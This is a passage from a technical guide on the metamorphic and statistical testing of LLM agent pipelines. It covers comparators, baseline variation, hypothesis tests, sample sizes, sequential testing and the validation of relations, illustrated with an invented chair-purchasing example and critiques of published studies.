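Requiring two traces to contain the same calls in the same order would cause many false alarms, because it rarely matters whether an agent looks up Birch or Alder first. A more tolerant comparator keeps only the calls that change something and ignores their order, but it counts repetitions, so ordering the chairs twice is still a difference. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses this method to compare calls with the reference solutions of τ²-bench, matching them by tool name and standardised arguments. A tester without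 reference solutions can compare against the calls from the source run instead.

Some actions must still happen in a particular order. In one of the same study's airline tasks, the agent had to upgrade a basic-economy ticket before changing its flights, because the policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy. The tester should therefore add checks for required orderings, such as confirmation before cancellation, and for the lookups that must come before each change.

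The comparator also has to match each call with its result. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that the original labelling program for a set of older benchmark traces matched calls with results by call number. Most of the traces reused call numbers, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results.

If the agent skips the authorisation check in both runs, the traces match and comparing them won't show the error. The tester has to check each trace separately against the rule, as AgenTest does.

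### Measuring the comparator's own errors

A tester can estimate how often a comparator is wrong with about 100 hand-labelled pairs of outputs:

1. Collect pairs of source and follow-up runs from the actual pipeline. If real differences are rare, add some by editing a fault into a correct run. Lin and colleagues did this to test their judge, changing one reply so that it stated a wrong value or skipped a confirmation. Edited faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the tester should report them separately.
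2. Have two people label every pair independently, without showing them the comparator's verdict.
3. Measure how well they agree, then settle the disagreements and record the reasons.
4. Run the comparator on the same pairs and count its misses and false alarms.

For step 3, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of cases on which the two people agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. In 74% of conversations, Im's annotators agreed on whether the agent had followed the policy. But both answered "yes" so often that they would have agreed on about 63% by chance, so κ was only 0.31. With labels this uncertain, some of a comparator's apparent errors may be the annotators' errors.

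In the invented example above, a threshold of 0.90 missed 18 of 40 real differences (a miss rate *m* of 45%) and raised false alarms on 12 of 60 equivalent pairs (a false-alarm rate *a* of 20%). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 31% to 60% for *m* and from 12% to 32% for *a*. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of pairs and measure the errors on another. Even then, results from a single fresh set can be misleading. Frias tuned a combination of cosine similarity and shared words on one set of texts, and it scored 75% and 53% on two others.

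The two rates also help to interpret later results. If the comparator reports a difference in a share *q* of new pairs, the estimated share with a real difference is

(*q* − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*)

With *q* = 27%, this gives 0.07/0.35 = 20%. The estimate is rough, because a false-alarm rate of 12% instead of 20% would raise it to 35%. Zhang and colleagues discuss this correction, usually called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and point out that it can't help with a gate that never reports a quality problem, like the coffee brand's.

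The judge's measured error rates apply only to outputs like those in the sample. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that these rates can depend on the traces the judge reads, so a tester generally can't reuse one agent's rates for another. When the company changes the model behind its purchasing pipeline, the tester should label a new sample.

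## How can a real violation be told from random variation?

Suppose the company runs the pipeline ten times on the same chair purchase without changing anything, and it recommends Alder nine times and Birch once. If the tester had happened to reverse the order of the offers just before the run that chose Birch, they might have wrongly concluded that the new order caused the change. The tester therefore first has to measure how often the recommendation varies across identical runs.

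### The baseline disagreement rate

The baseline disagreement rate is how often two runs on the same unchanged input give outputs that are not equivalent. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the pipeline gives answer *i*. Two independent runs both give answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ², so they agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², and

baseline disagreement rate = 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²

If the pipeline recommends Alder 90% of the time and Birch 10%, two independent runs on the same input will disagree 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 18% of the time. The pipeline would therefore violate an invariance relation that often even if the transformation had no effect.

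If reversing the offers shifts the split to 80/20, a source run and a follow-up run agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. They therefore disagree in 26% of pairs, which is only 8 percentage points above the baseline.

The excess is a crude measure, though. If the new order instead made the pipeline choose Alder every time, source and follow-up would disagree in only 10% of pairs, 8 points below the baseline, even though the order would have changed the recommendations just as much. It is safer to compare how often each answer occurs in the source and follow-up runs, which is 90% against 80% in the earlier example and 90% against 100% in this one.

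A few runs give only a rough estimate of the baseline. If nine of ten runs answer Alder and one answers Birch, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20%. But the 95% confidence interval for Alder's true share is 60% to 98%, which corresponds to a baseline between 4% and 48%. The tester should measure the baseline with the same comparator as the relation, so that it also includes the comparator's false alarms.

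Some of this variation remains even if the tester lowers the temperature or fixes the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, explain that parallel calculations on graphics chips can still differ, and that some common functions have no repeatable version. Even if fixing the seed made every run identical, the tester would see only one of the recommendations the company might get in practice.

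### Statistical metamorphic testing

In 2007 Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for programs that behave randomly. The relation applies to the distribution of outputs instead of a single pair of outputs. For the chair purchase, reversing the order of the offers must not change how often the pipeline recommends each supplier, and raising a losing offer's price must not make that supplier win more often. The tester runs the pipeline many times on each input and uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance.

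Guderlei and Mayer tried this on a single mathematical routine. In *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, Yoo (2010) applied it to a program that searches randomly for the most valuable set of software features a company can afford to build. The order of the listed features should make no difference, so Yoo ran the program 30 times with the original order and 30 times with a new one, then used a rank-sum test to check whether solutions from one set of runs tended to score higher.

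Yoo seeded 86 faults and tried the relation on nine versions of the problem. It caught between 24 and 50 of the faults, depending on the version, but a simple time limit caught 22 of these because they made the program run forever. The statistical comparison caught only 2 to 28 of the other 64. Some faults, such as a badly chosen starting value, did no harm on easier problems. The relation also can't reveal a fault that lowers the scores equally for both orders.

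Yoo's experiment also included ten code changes that did not affect the program's behavior. They set off 11 false alarms in 90 tests, or 12%, more than the 5% testers usually accept. Rehman and Izurieta did better with seven relations for two neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training starts from random weights, so they trained each network repeatedly and compared the sets of results. This exposed 86% of the seeded faults.

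A hypothesis test can report a difference that is due to chance or miss a real one. Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, criticised earlier work for controlling only one of these errors at a time. They also tested both the average output and how widely the outputs vary, because comparing averages alone can miss an obvious change. For example, if a pipeline that always bought chairs at €100 starts alternating between €80 and €120, the average price stays the same.

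These tests assume that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. An agent that edits records or keeps a memory breaks this assumption unless the tester restores the database and clears the memory before every run. Bhardwaj adds that the model's supplier may reuse stored answers to identical requests, which makes the baseline look too low, or may update the model during testing. Mixing source and follow-up runs in random order helps with updates because both groups then include runs from before and after the change.

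### The unchanged input as a control

The repeated source runs serve the same purpose as the untreated group in a medical trial. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this into a procedure for free text:

1. Run the system *k* times on the source input and *k* times on the follow-up input.
2. Calculate how similar the source outputs are to each other, and how similar they are to the follow-up outputs.
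3. Measure how far these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Pool all 2*k* outputs, divide them at random into two groups of *k* and measure the difference again. Repeat this *B* times.

If the transformation has no effect, the real division into source and follow-up is just another random one. The *p*-value is therefore

*p* = (1 + number of random divisions with at least as large a difference) / (1 + *B*)

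This is a permutation test. It needs no further runs of the model, because step 4 only reshuffles outputs that the tester already has.

The same idea works with extracted supplier names and simple counting, and it needs very few runs when the effect is large and consistent. Suppose the tester ran each version five times and, as in the earlier example, the pipeline always recommended Alder with Cedar's offer and Birch without it. There are 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, and only 2 of them completely separate the Alders from the Birches, so *p* is 2/252, or about 0.8%.

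Ten runs on each side are too few to detect a small effect. Suppose the source runs give nine Alders and one Birch, and the follow-up runs give eight Alders and two Birches. Three Birches can't be split evenly between two groups, so every possible division produces a difference at least this large, and *p* is 1.

Rauba and colleagues shuffle the outputs rather than the similarity scores because the scores aren't independent. Ten runs on each side yield 100 comparisons between source and follow-up, but a single odd memo affects ten of them. Treating all 100 as independent would make chance differences look significant. The method can only detect differences that change its similarity score. Their score is the cosine similarity of embeddings, which may barely change when a "not" reverses the recommendation, so for a purchase it is better to compare the suppliers extracted from the memos.

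### Pairing across tasks

Running the pipeline many times on one purchase shows how it handles that purchase, but the company wants to know how it handles purchases in general. The pipeline makes the same recommendation every time when one offer is clearly superior, but its recommendations vary when the offers are nearly tied. Comparing runs with and without the transformation within each purchase keeps these differences from obscuring the transformation's effect.

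The tester can run each purchase three times: once on the source input, once more on the same input as a control, and once on the follow-up input. Then the tester records whether the control and the follow-up each differ from the first run. The numbers here are invented:

| | Follow-up agrees | Follow-up differs |
|---|---|---|
| Control agrees | 73 | 15 |
| Control differs | 5 | 7 |

The follow-up differed in 22 of the 100 purchases and the control in 12. Only the 20 purchases where exactly one of them differed can show whether the transformation matters, and in 15 of those it was the follow-up. If the transformation has no effect, the follow-up and the control are equally likely to be the one that differs, like heads and tails in a coin toss. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.1%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

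Without the control, the tester would have only the 22% figure. In the tests of single language models described earlier, Cho and colleagues reran every violated group nine times. Those reruns show how often a violation recurs, but not how often the model's outputs would have differed without any change to the input.

Other relations need no control because they allow no exceptions. If the company has removed the agent's permission to change a request's status, even one run in which the agent changes it is an error. Repeating the test only helps to estimate how often the error occurs. If *n* independent runs contain no violation, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 100 clean runs still allow for a rate of up to about 3%.

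A tester can also require a relation to hold with a minimum probability. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) does this for follow-up tests generated from one source case, and uses a hypothesis test to decide whether enough of them pass. With a minimum of 95%, 59 passes in a row would be enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. But a pipeline with a baseline disagreement rate of 18% could not meet this requirement under an invariance relation, even if the transformation had no effect on its output.

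### How many runs are enough?

In the earlier shift from 90/10 to 80/20, Alder's share falls from *p*₀ = 0.90 to *p*₁ = 0.80. The number of runs needed to detect this fall depends on the chosen significance level and power. The significance level is the accepted probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, here 5% in a one-sided test that counts only falls. The power is the probability of detecting a fall of this size, here 90%. The corresponding standard normal values are 1.645 and 1.282. The same calculation applies to an agent's pass rate on tasks with known answers.

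If the tester already knows the baseline precisely, for instance from thousands of recorded runs of the same version, only the follow-up input needs new runs:

*n* = (1.645 · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.282 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

This gives (0.4935 + 0.5128)² / 0.01, or about 101 runs. Usually the tester has to estimate both shares, and then each side needs

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² · (*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

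This is 8.564 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 214 runs per side and 428 in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the fall:

| Fall in the share | Runs with a known baseline | Runs per side if both are estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 362 | 745 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 101 | 214 |
| 0.90 to 0.70 | 29 | 64 |
| 0.90 to 0.60 | 14 | 31 |

The last row is only a rough guide because the normal distribution is a poor approximation for so few runs. Published figures can also be too low. Bhardwaj puts the number of runs needed to detect a ten-point fall at about 100 in one place and 109 in another, but the formula the paper cites for both gives about 190.

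### Three verdicts and stopping early

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework, has a third verdict, "inconclusive", so that testers don't have to pass or fail an agent without enough evidence. It runs the agent repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of acceptable runs. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a required threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The interval is 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

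When comparing two versions of an agent, AgentAssay reports a failure only if the observed fall in performance is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum, δ. This avoids alarms about trivial changes, but it weakens the test more than Bhardwaj acknowledges. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time. So when δ is ten points, even 214 runs per side give the tester only about a 50% chance of detecting a ten-point fall, not the promised 90%. Setting δ to five points would fix this, because with 214 runs a fall has to be almost six points to be significant anyway.

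Testers can often save runs by checking the evidence as it comes in. They can't simply repeat an ordinary significance test after every run and stop at the first alarm, because each look is another chance of a false one. AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for this purpose. It keeps a running score of how much better a pass rate of 0.80 explains the results than a rate of 0.90:

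- Each success adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118.
- Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693.
- If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, the agent passes.
- If it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89, the agent fails.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. If the true rate is either 0.90 or 0.80, the paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, roughly half as many as the fixed test with a known baseline. (The paper states 52 and 34.) The test takes longest when the true rate is between these values, averaging about 80 runs near 0.85. Some tests will run much longer, so the tester should set a maximum number of runs.

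This version compares the agent with a fixed rate, so it doesn't directly suit comparing source and follow-up inputs when both rates are unknown. A tester could apply the same idea to the paired design by scoring only the purchases where exactly one of the two runs differed.

### What AgentAssay's 7,605 trials tested

Bhardwaj evaluated the framework on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The agents did shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The 7,605 trials cost $227.

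One of the seven configurations in the first 5,250 trials was labelled "metamorphic analysis" and accounts for 750 of those trials. The paper proposes nine relations but reports no violation rates for them or for this configuration. It reports mainly how much the models' output lengths, costs and response times varied, so the trials provide no evidence about whether the relations hold or whether they find faults.

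The second part compared five ways of checking whether an agent has got worse. The results provide little evidence about how well these methods detect deterioration, because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced faults are still in preparation.

| Method | Average live runs per check | Saving | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | – | 0.00 |
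| Sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0.00 |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 80% | 0.86 |
| The same with an adjusted number of runs | 20.3 | 80% | 0.86 |
| Full system using recorded traces | 0 | 100% | 0.94 |

The sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time because no run failed. The 78% reduction in runs is therefore close to the best case. Testing an agent that fails one run in ten would take more than twice as many runs.

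A fingerprint summarises a trace in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. It could be useful for metamorphic testing, since a transformation may change how an agent works without changing its answer. But the reported power of 0.86 is hard to interpret, because power is the probability of detecting a real change, and without a known change in the experiment, nobody can tell a correct detection from a false alarm.

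The "100%" saving comes from analysing recorded traces instead of making new runs. This works for checking whether past runs broke a rule, but not for checking whether a new version has got worse, because the new version has no recorded traces yet. Bhardwaj makes the same point elsewhere in the paper.

Recorded traces alone are rarely enough to test metamorphic relations. The paper argues that violation rates from recorded pairs are unbiased, but the pairs have to exist first. The company's archive contains the chair purchase with the offers in the order they arrived. Unless someone has already run it with the offers reversed, the tester has to pay for that run. Recorded traces can still replace the source runs if they come from the same version and the same input, which saves up to half the cost. A tester who improves the comparator can also apply it to old pairs without running the agent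 again.

### Testing many relations at once

Six of the eight relations for the chair purchase require the same supplier. If the tester checks each at a significance level of 5% and none of the transformations has any effect, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%, assuming independent tests. With 20 relations it would be 64%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% limit by the number of relations, so each of the six needs a *p*-value of at most 0.0083. AgentAssay uses Holm's refinement, which is never stricter and often finds more violations. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/6, 0.05/5, 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Suppose the *p*-values are 0.002, 0.009, 0.011, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. The first three are below their limits of 0.0083, 0.01 and 0.0125. The fourth exceeds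 its limit of 0.0167, so the tester reports three violations. The tester would have reported only one with Bonferroni's correction and four without any correction.

The correction applies to everything the tester tried, including relations left out of the final list. It makes the significance level stricter, which requires more runs. Detecting the fall from 0.90 to 0.80 takes about 338 runs per side at a level of 0.0083, compared with 214 at 0.05.

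### A test budget

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The runs in the paper's own experiments were far simpler and cost about 3 cents each on average. At $5 a run, the company could test its six relations on the chair purchase in several ways. All the plans look for a ten-point fall in Alder's share:

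| Plan | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One relation only | 2 × 214 = 428 | $2,140 |
| Six relations, each with its own source runs | 12 × 338 = 4,056 | $20,280 |
| Six relations sharing one set of source runs | 7 × 338 = 2,366 | $11,830 |
| Quick screening, then new runs for two suspects | 7 × 30 + 3 × 263 = 999 | $4,995 |

Sharing the source runs saves over $8,000, and Holm's correction still works because it doesn't require independent tests. However, an unlucky set of source runs affects all six comparisons.

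The last plan starts with 30 runs per input and a loose significance level of 20%. On average, about one of the six relations will look suspicious by chance. The tester then repeats the suspicious relations with new runs and has to correct for multiple comparisons only among those. Two suspicious relations would take 263 runs each, plus 263 for the source input. The plan needs fewer runs because it accepts more misses. The first stage would flag only about 60% of ten-point falls, but almost 90% of twenty-point falls.

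The screening plan is probably sensible for most companies, since a pipeline whose choice changes in one purchase out of ten will cause less trouble than one whose choice changes in one out of five. If an error could be very expensive, or if the pipeline handles thousands of purchases a year, spending the full $11,830 may be worthwhile. The company can also save money by testing a single stage, such as running only the reader agent if the tester suspects that the order of the offers causes it to make mistakes.

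## How do testers know that a relation is valid?

Statistics can show that a transformation changed the pipeline's recommendations, but not that the change was an error. The new recommendations may be correct if the relation is wrong or the transformation altered the task. In the tests of single language models described earlier, Cho and colleagues found that up to 70% of reported violations were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task.

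### A wrong relation or a faulty transformation

Suppose the company's approval rules read: "Orders from suppliers with a standing contract need the department head's approval. Orders above €20,000 need the finance director's approval. Apply the first rule that fits." A tester assumes that the order of the rules doesn't matter and swaps them. For a €40,000 order from a supplier with a standing contract, the pipeline now requests approval from the finance director instead of the department head. The tester made the swap correctly, and the pipeline followed the rules both times. The relation is invalid because the order of the rules determines which one applies when both fit.

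In another test, a language model paraphrases the purchase request, and the tester expects the same supplier to win. The model changes "The chairs must arrive by 14 January" to "The chairs should arrive by 14 January". A cheap supplier that delivers on 20 January was ineligible under the original wording but can win under the new one. The relation is valid, since a true paraphrase should not change the winner, but this follow-up input isn't a true paraphrase.

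The tester has to drop the relation about the approval rules or restrict it to rules without a priority. The paraphrasing relation can stay, but the tester should discard this follow-up input and improve the transformation.

A test can also fail for a third reason, which Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, treat separately. Their tool generates tests for LLM judges, and they call a test valid only if the relation fits what the judge should measure (*A*), the follow-up text really contains the intended change (*Z*), and the relation applies to this particular case (*I*). The tie that goes to the earlier offer is such a case, because the reordering relation holds for other purchases but not for that one. The probability that a test is valid is

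*P*(*A*) · *P*(*Z* | *A*) · *P*(*I* | *A*, *Z*)

If these are 90%, 90% and 95%, only 77% of the tests are valid.

Ludwick and Hsiao also explain why testers can't simply reuse a list of relations from another project. Changing the formatting should not affect a judge that checks whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it may rightly affect one that rates how professional a text looks. Adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but can raise one for coverage.

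False alarms make up a larger share of the reports as the pipeline improves. Suppose 50 of 1,000 follow-up inputs contain a slip that changes the right answer, and the pipeline handles all 50 correctly. The tester gets 50 false alarms. If the pipeline makes real errors in 100 of the other tests, a third of the reports are false. Once the company has fixed all but 20 of these errors, 71% of the reports are false.

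### Transformations that change the meaning

Zheng and colleagues warn that many publicly shared code transformations change what the code does, citing *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* by Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025). Hort and colleagues wanted to improve models that detect security flaws by taking a vote over their predictions for several equivalent versions of the same code. They found 28 publications with 94 transformations that supposedly preserve the code's behaviour. They took 39 transformations from four of these publications, which had shared several that worked on C or C++. They checked up to 20 rewritten functions per transformation by hand and found that 23 of the 39 transformations changed what the code does.

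Even a simple rewrite can change how a program behaves. Nine of the 28 publications turned "for" loops into "while" loops. A "for" loop moves its counter forward after every pass, even if the program skips the rest of that pass. In a careless "while" version, the program may also skip the line that moves the counter, and then the loop never ends.

The 59% is the share of transformations that Hort and colleagues rejected, not the share of rewritten functions that were wrong. They rejected a transformation if they found any function whose behavior it had changed, so some of the 23 may fail only rarely. The 16 that passed may also fail on some functions. If a tester checks 20 random functions and finds no error, the transformation could still be wrong in up to about 14% of cases, with 95% confidence.

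Changes to ordinary text have similar problems. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026), people checked 96 prompts at each of three typo rates. Both the meaning and the key information survived in 88 prompts at the lowest rate, but in only 68 at the highest. A tester who adds many typos to be thorough may therefore produce many invalid tests.

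Tran (2026) used a language model to judge whether each kind of change in *perturber*, a tool with 68 ways of changing a text, preserved the text's meaning. Changes of layout always passed. Changes to words, such as typos, synonyms and dropped words, passed 74% of the time. The average for all the changes that the tool classes as preserving meaning was 67%, although some of the rejections were probably the judge's mistakes. The checks also exposed two defects in the tool, which Tran corrected.

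The judge also wrongly accepted some rewrites. One rewrite of "What is the capital of France" begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the beginning, but a "why" question is very unlikely to have the same answer.

Such errors can occur even when a relation is provably valid. *LGMT* (2026) derives its relations from first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every A is a B", and expresses the test cases in ordinary English. The paper still counts false alarms in which the English no longer matches the formula.

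### Language models as authors of relations

Thinking of relations takes time and knowledge of the field, so researchers have tried using language models to propose them. In *Can ChatGPT advance software testing intelligence?* (2023), Luu, Liu and Chen asked GPT-4 for 100 relations for each of nine systems. Two experts classified each candidate as correct, incorrect or too vague to judge.

| System | Correct candidates (of 100) | Already tested with metamorphic relations? |
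|---|---|---|
| Sum of a list | 96 | Yes |
| Object detection for self-driving cars | 48 | Yes |
| Shortest path | 37 | Yes |
| Sine | 15 | Yes |
| Frequency analysis | 13 | No |
| Linear regression | 8 | Yes |
| Traffic-light control | 3 | No |
| Home security camera | 2 | No |
| Weather forecasting | 0 | No |

About a quarter of the candidates were correct. The average was 41% for the five systems that researchers had tested this way before and 4.5% for the other four. GPT-4 may have reproduced published relations from its training data, but three of the other four systems are also complicated, which could explain much of the gap. The poor result for the sine function is surprising because textbooks contain many correct relations for it.

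Many candidates were true but useless for testing. For example, one relation generated by GPT-4 was that the coefficients of a regression "may be affected" if missing data are replaced with a constant. No program can violate this, because it allows the coefficients to change or stay the same. Luu and colleagues made the relation testable by requiring the new value to lie on the fitted line. The coefficients must then stay the same, because a point on the line adds no error and the old line is still the best fit.

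Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?*, repeated the exercise with 37 systems and two models from November 2023. According to the conference programme, 34% of GPT-3.5's candidates and 50% of GPT-4's were valid, while another version of the abstract gives 30% and 44%. In both versions, more than 80% of the valid relations were new. This study and Luu's are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

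Better instructions and expert feedback can help. Zheng and colleagues describe SVPrompt-MR, a 2025 method that has the model check its own proposals against rules from the field, runs them on the program and revises the prompt after expert feedback. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, the method found all 44 relations that experts had identified, plus 24 others. Because experts helped revise the prompt, this result doesn't show what a model can do alone, and the two counts don't show how many invalid candidates the experts had to reject.

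Some studies measure properties that are easier to assess than validity. *Repository-Aware Metamorphic Relation Generation for Augmented Reality Applications using Large Language Models* (2026) scores whether a relation is well formed, for instance whether it names the part of the program to test, so a false relation can get full marks. In *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024), three practitioners at Siemens found 49 of 64 generated relations understandable, but an understandable relation can still be false.

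### Results from 2026

*MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) filters out many invalid relations automatically. It looks for functions in a Java program that belong together, such as one that encrypts a text and one that decrypts it. A language model then proposes a relation between them, for example that decrypting an encrypted text must return the original text. The tool tries the relation on about ten more inputs, using both the original program and a copy with a seeded fault. It keeps the relation only if it holds more often in the original program than in the faulty copy, or always holds in both.

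Under one of the rejected relations, encrypting a text with the default alphabet should give the same result as encrypting it with any alphabet the user chooses. The relation held for only 20% of the inputs in the original program. A seeded fault made the copy ignore the user's alphabet, so the relation held every time. A relation that holds more often in a faulty program than in the original is probably wrong.

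With four models from 2024 and 2025, between 5.5% and 14.2% of the tool's executable tests were false alarms, compared with 10.8% to 20.7% when Xu and colleagues simply asked the models for tests. The tool's tests also found 44% of 50 real bugs. But the researchers counted a test as valid if the latest version of the program passed it. This measure therefore counts a trivial relation as valid and a correct relation that exposes an unknown bug as a false alarm.

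This would be a serious weakness in the chair purchase, where filtering relations on the assumption that the existing pipeline was correct might well have removed the only one that revealed the analyst agent's wrong formula.

Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 derive relations from the description of each judge. For five judging criteria, this produced 108 different relations that fitted the task, while a competing tool with a fixed list written by people had only seven. Language models also decided which tests were valid, so these counts could be too high. Human labels provide some independent evidence of validity. The researchers ranked 11 models by how well they passed the tests for faithfulness, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The competing tool's correlation was 0.10. Tests that were mostly invalid would be unlikely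 to match human labels this closely.

Models can transform structured inputs very reliably. Zheng and colleagues report that a 2026 system by Cañizares and colleagues, using reasoning models, produced correct follow-up inputs more than 99% of the time for data centres, self-driving cars and automata (simple abstract machines). Free text is harder to transform, partly because language is ambiguous, as Terragni notes.

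### Stable judgements can be wrong

Bose, Alebachew and Brown (2025), in *LLMs in Debate*, tested whether testers can trust a language model's verdict on a relation if it stays the same over several reviews. They gave models pieces of code from augmented reality apps, which overlay graphics on a camera image, and asked whether certain relations applied to the code. They then reworded the relations and checked whether the verdicts changed.

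StarCoder and CodeLlama, two older open models trained on code, were more stable than the general-purpose model Gemma. But some of CodeLlama's stable verdicts disagreed with human labels, and rewording would not have revealed these errors because the verdicts stayed the same. When several models debated a relation, their verdicts became more stable and moved closer to the human labels. Debate may therefore be worth the extra model calls, but the tester still needs some human labels to check whether it worked.

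### Validating a relation

The best starting point is a specification. For example, under the company's purchasing rules, an offer's score doesn't depend on the other offers, which is enough to prove that withdrawing a losing offer can't change the winner when there is no tie.

Few tasks allow such proofs. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that testers usually guess relations, extract them from existing material or collect them from many people, so nobody can be sure they are valid. Optimization is an exception. If a program looks for the cheapest combination of offers that meets a deadline, a later deadline cannot raise the lowest cost, because every combination that met the old deadline also meets the new one.

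When a language model derives the relations, it should cite the rule behind each one. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated oil cooler in a ship's engine. In one relation, if the engine load rises while the other inputs stay the same, the oil should eventually get hotter. The relation lists the requirements it came from by number, so an engineer can look them up. A separate agent then checks the relation against the specification. The researchers tried this on only one system.

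Specifications leave things out, so people who know the work should review the relations too. The company could ask two buyers, separately, to describe a purchase in which the relation would fail. This requires more thought than judging whether the relation looks reasonable, and a good counterexample often shows which condition the relation is missing. If the buyers disagree, the relation may be worded unclearly. Luu's two experts disagreed on 64 of 900 candidates, mainly because the descriptions were vague.

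The tester can also try the relation on cases with known answers. For the chair purchase, the tester could take 30 past purchases, apply the transformation and have buyers who haven't seen the originals choose a supplier for each. If the right choice changes when it shouldn't, either the relation or the transformation is faulty. Even if this happens in none of the 30 cases, up to about 10% of purchases could still be exceptions to the relation. Buyers' time is expensive, but the company needs it only once per relation. If the rules are purely arithmetical, a short program can try thousands of invented purchases instead.

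None of this shows that a particular follow-up input is right. The tester has to check the inputs separately, with a method that doesn't depend on the transformation:

| Transformation | Check of the follow-up input | Exception to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a losing offer | Exactly one file is missing, and the others are identical | Relative scoring |
| Reverse the order of the offers | The same six files are present | A tie that the order of arrival decides |
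| Convert a PDF to text | Every price, date and footnote is still there | A logo or signature that the rules require |
| Paraphrase the request | Numbers, names and obligations match | Wording that the rules prescribe |

Ordinary code can do most of these checks. For paraphrases, it can compare numbers and names, and flag any change in words such as "must", "should", "not" and "only". A person should then read a random sample of the rest. Tran adds the precaution of measuring how much of the text changed. A transformation that barely alters anything will pass every check of meaning but test very little.

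### One model family in every role

A company that uses one model for everything risks repeating the same mistake at each step. If the model treats "must" and "should" as interchangeable, it may replace "must" with "should" in the paraphrase and then approve the two versions as equivalent. A pipeline that runs on the same model then reads both deadlines as strict, picks the same supplier twice and passes the test, although it misread the second request. With a more careful model, the pipeline correctly picks the cheaper supplier the second time, and the tester reports an error that the pipeline didn't make.

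Zheng and colleagues recommend using different model families to generate the tests, run them and judge the results, because models from one family may share training data and biases. Researchers don't always do this. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, for example, Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the models under test.

Using another model family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since different companies train their models on much of the same text. Tran's judge was a different model from the one that wrote the rewrites, and it still accepted the question that began with "Why did".

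The tester can measure how well the checking model works by planting errors, such as changing "must" to "should" in some paraphrases, and counting how many it catches. Tran ran a similar test with deliberate changes to the content, and the judge accepted about 15% of them. At that rate, seven or eight of the 50 faulty inputs in the earlier example would get through.

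## What have experiments on working agents found?

Researchers have tried metamorphic relations on agents that book flights, assess borrowers, repair software and control robots. They usually changed something that should make no difference, and the results often changed anyway. Some of the studies provide weaker evidence about testing a pipeline without labels, either because the researchers needed correct answers to detect this or because the "agent" only answered questions.

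### Rewording the request

The relations in ReliabilityBench compare end states, not wording. Gupta tested them on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have long since replaced both.

Gupta tested agents on three versions of each task. The first was the original. The second was lightly reworded, with synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints. The third was changed more heavily, adding paraphrasing, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Gupta ran two agent designs on every version, twice under normal conditions and twice with tools that sometimes failed.

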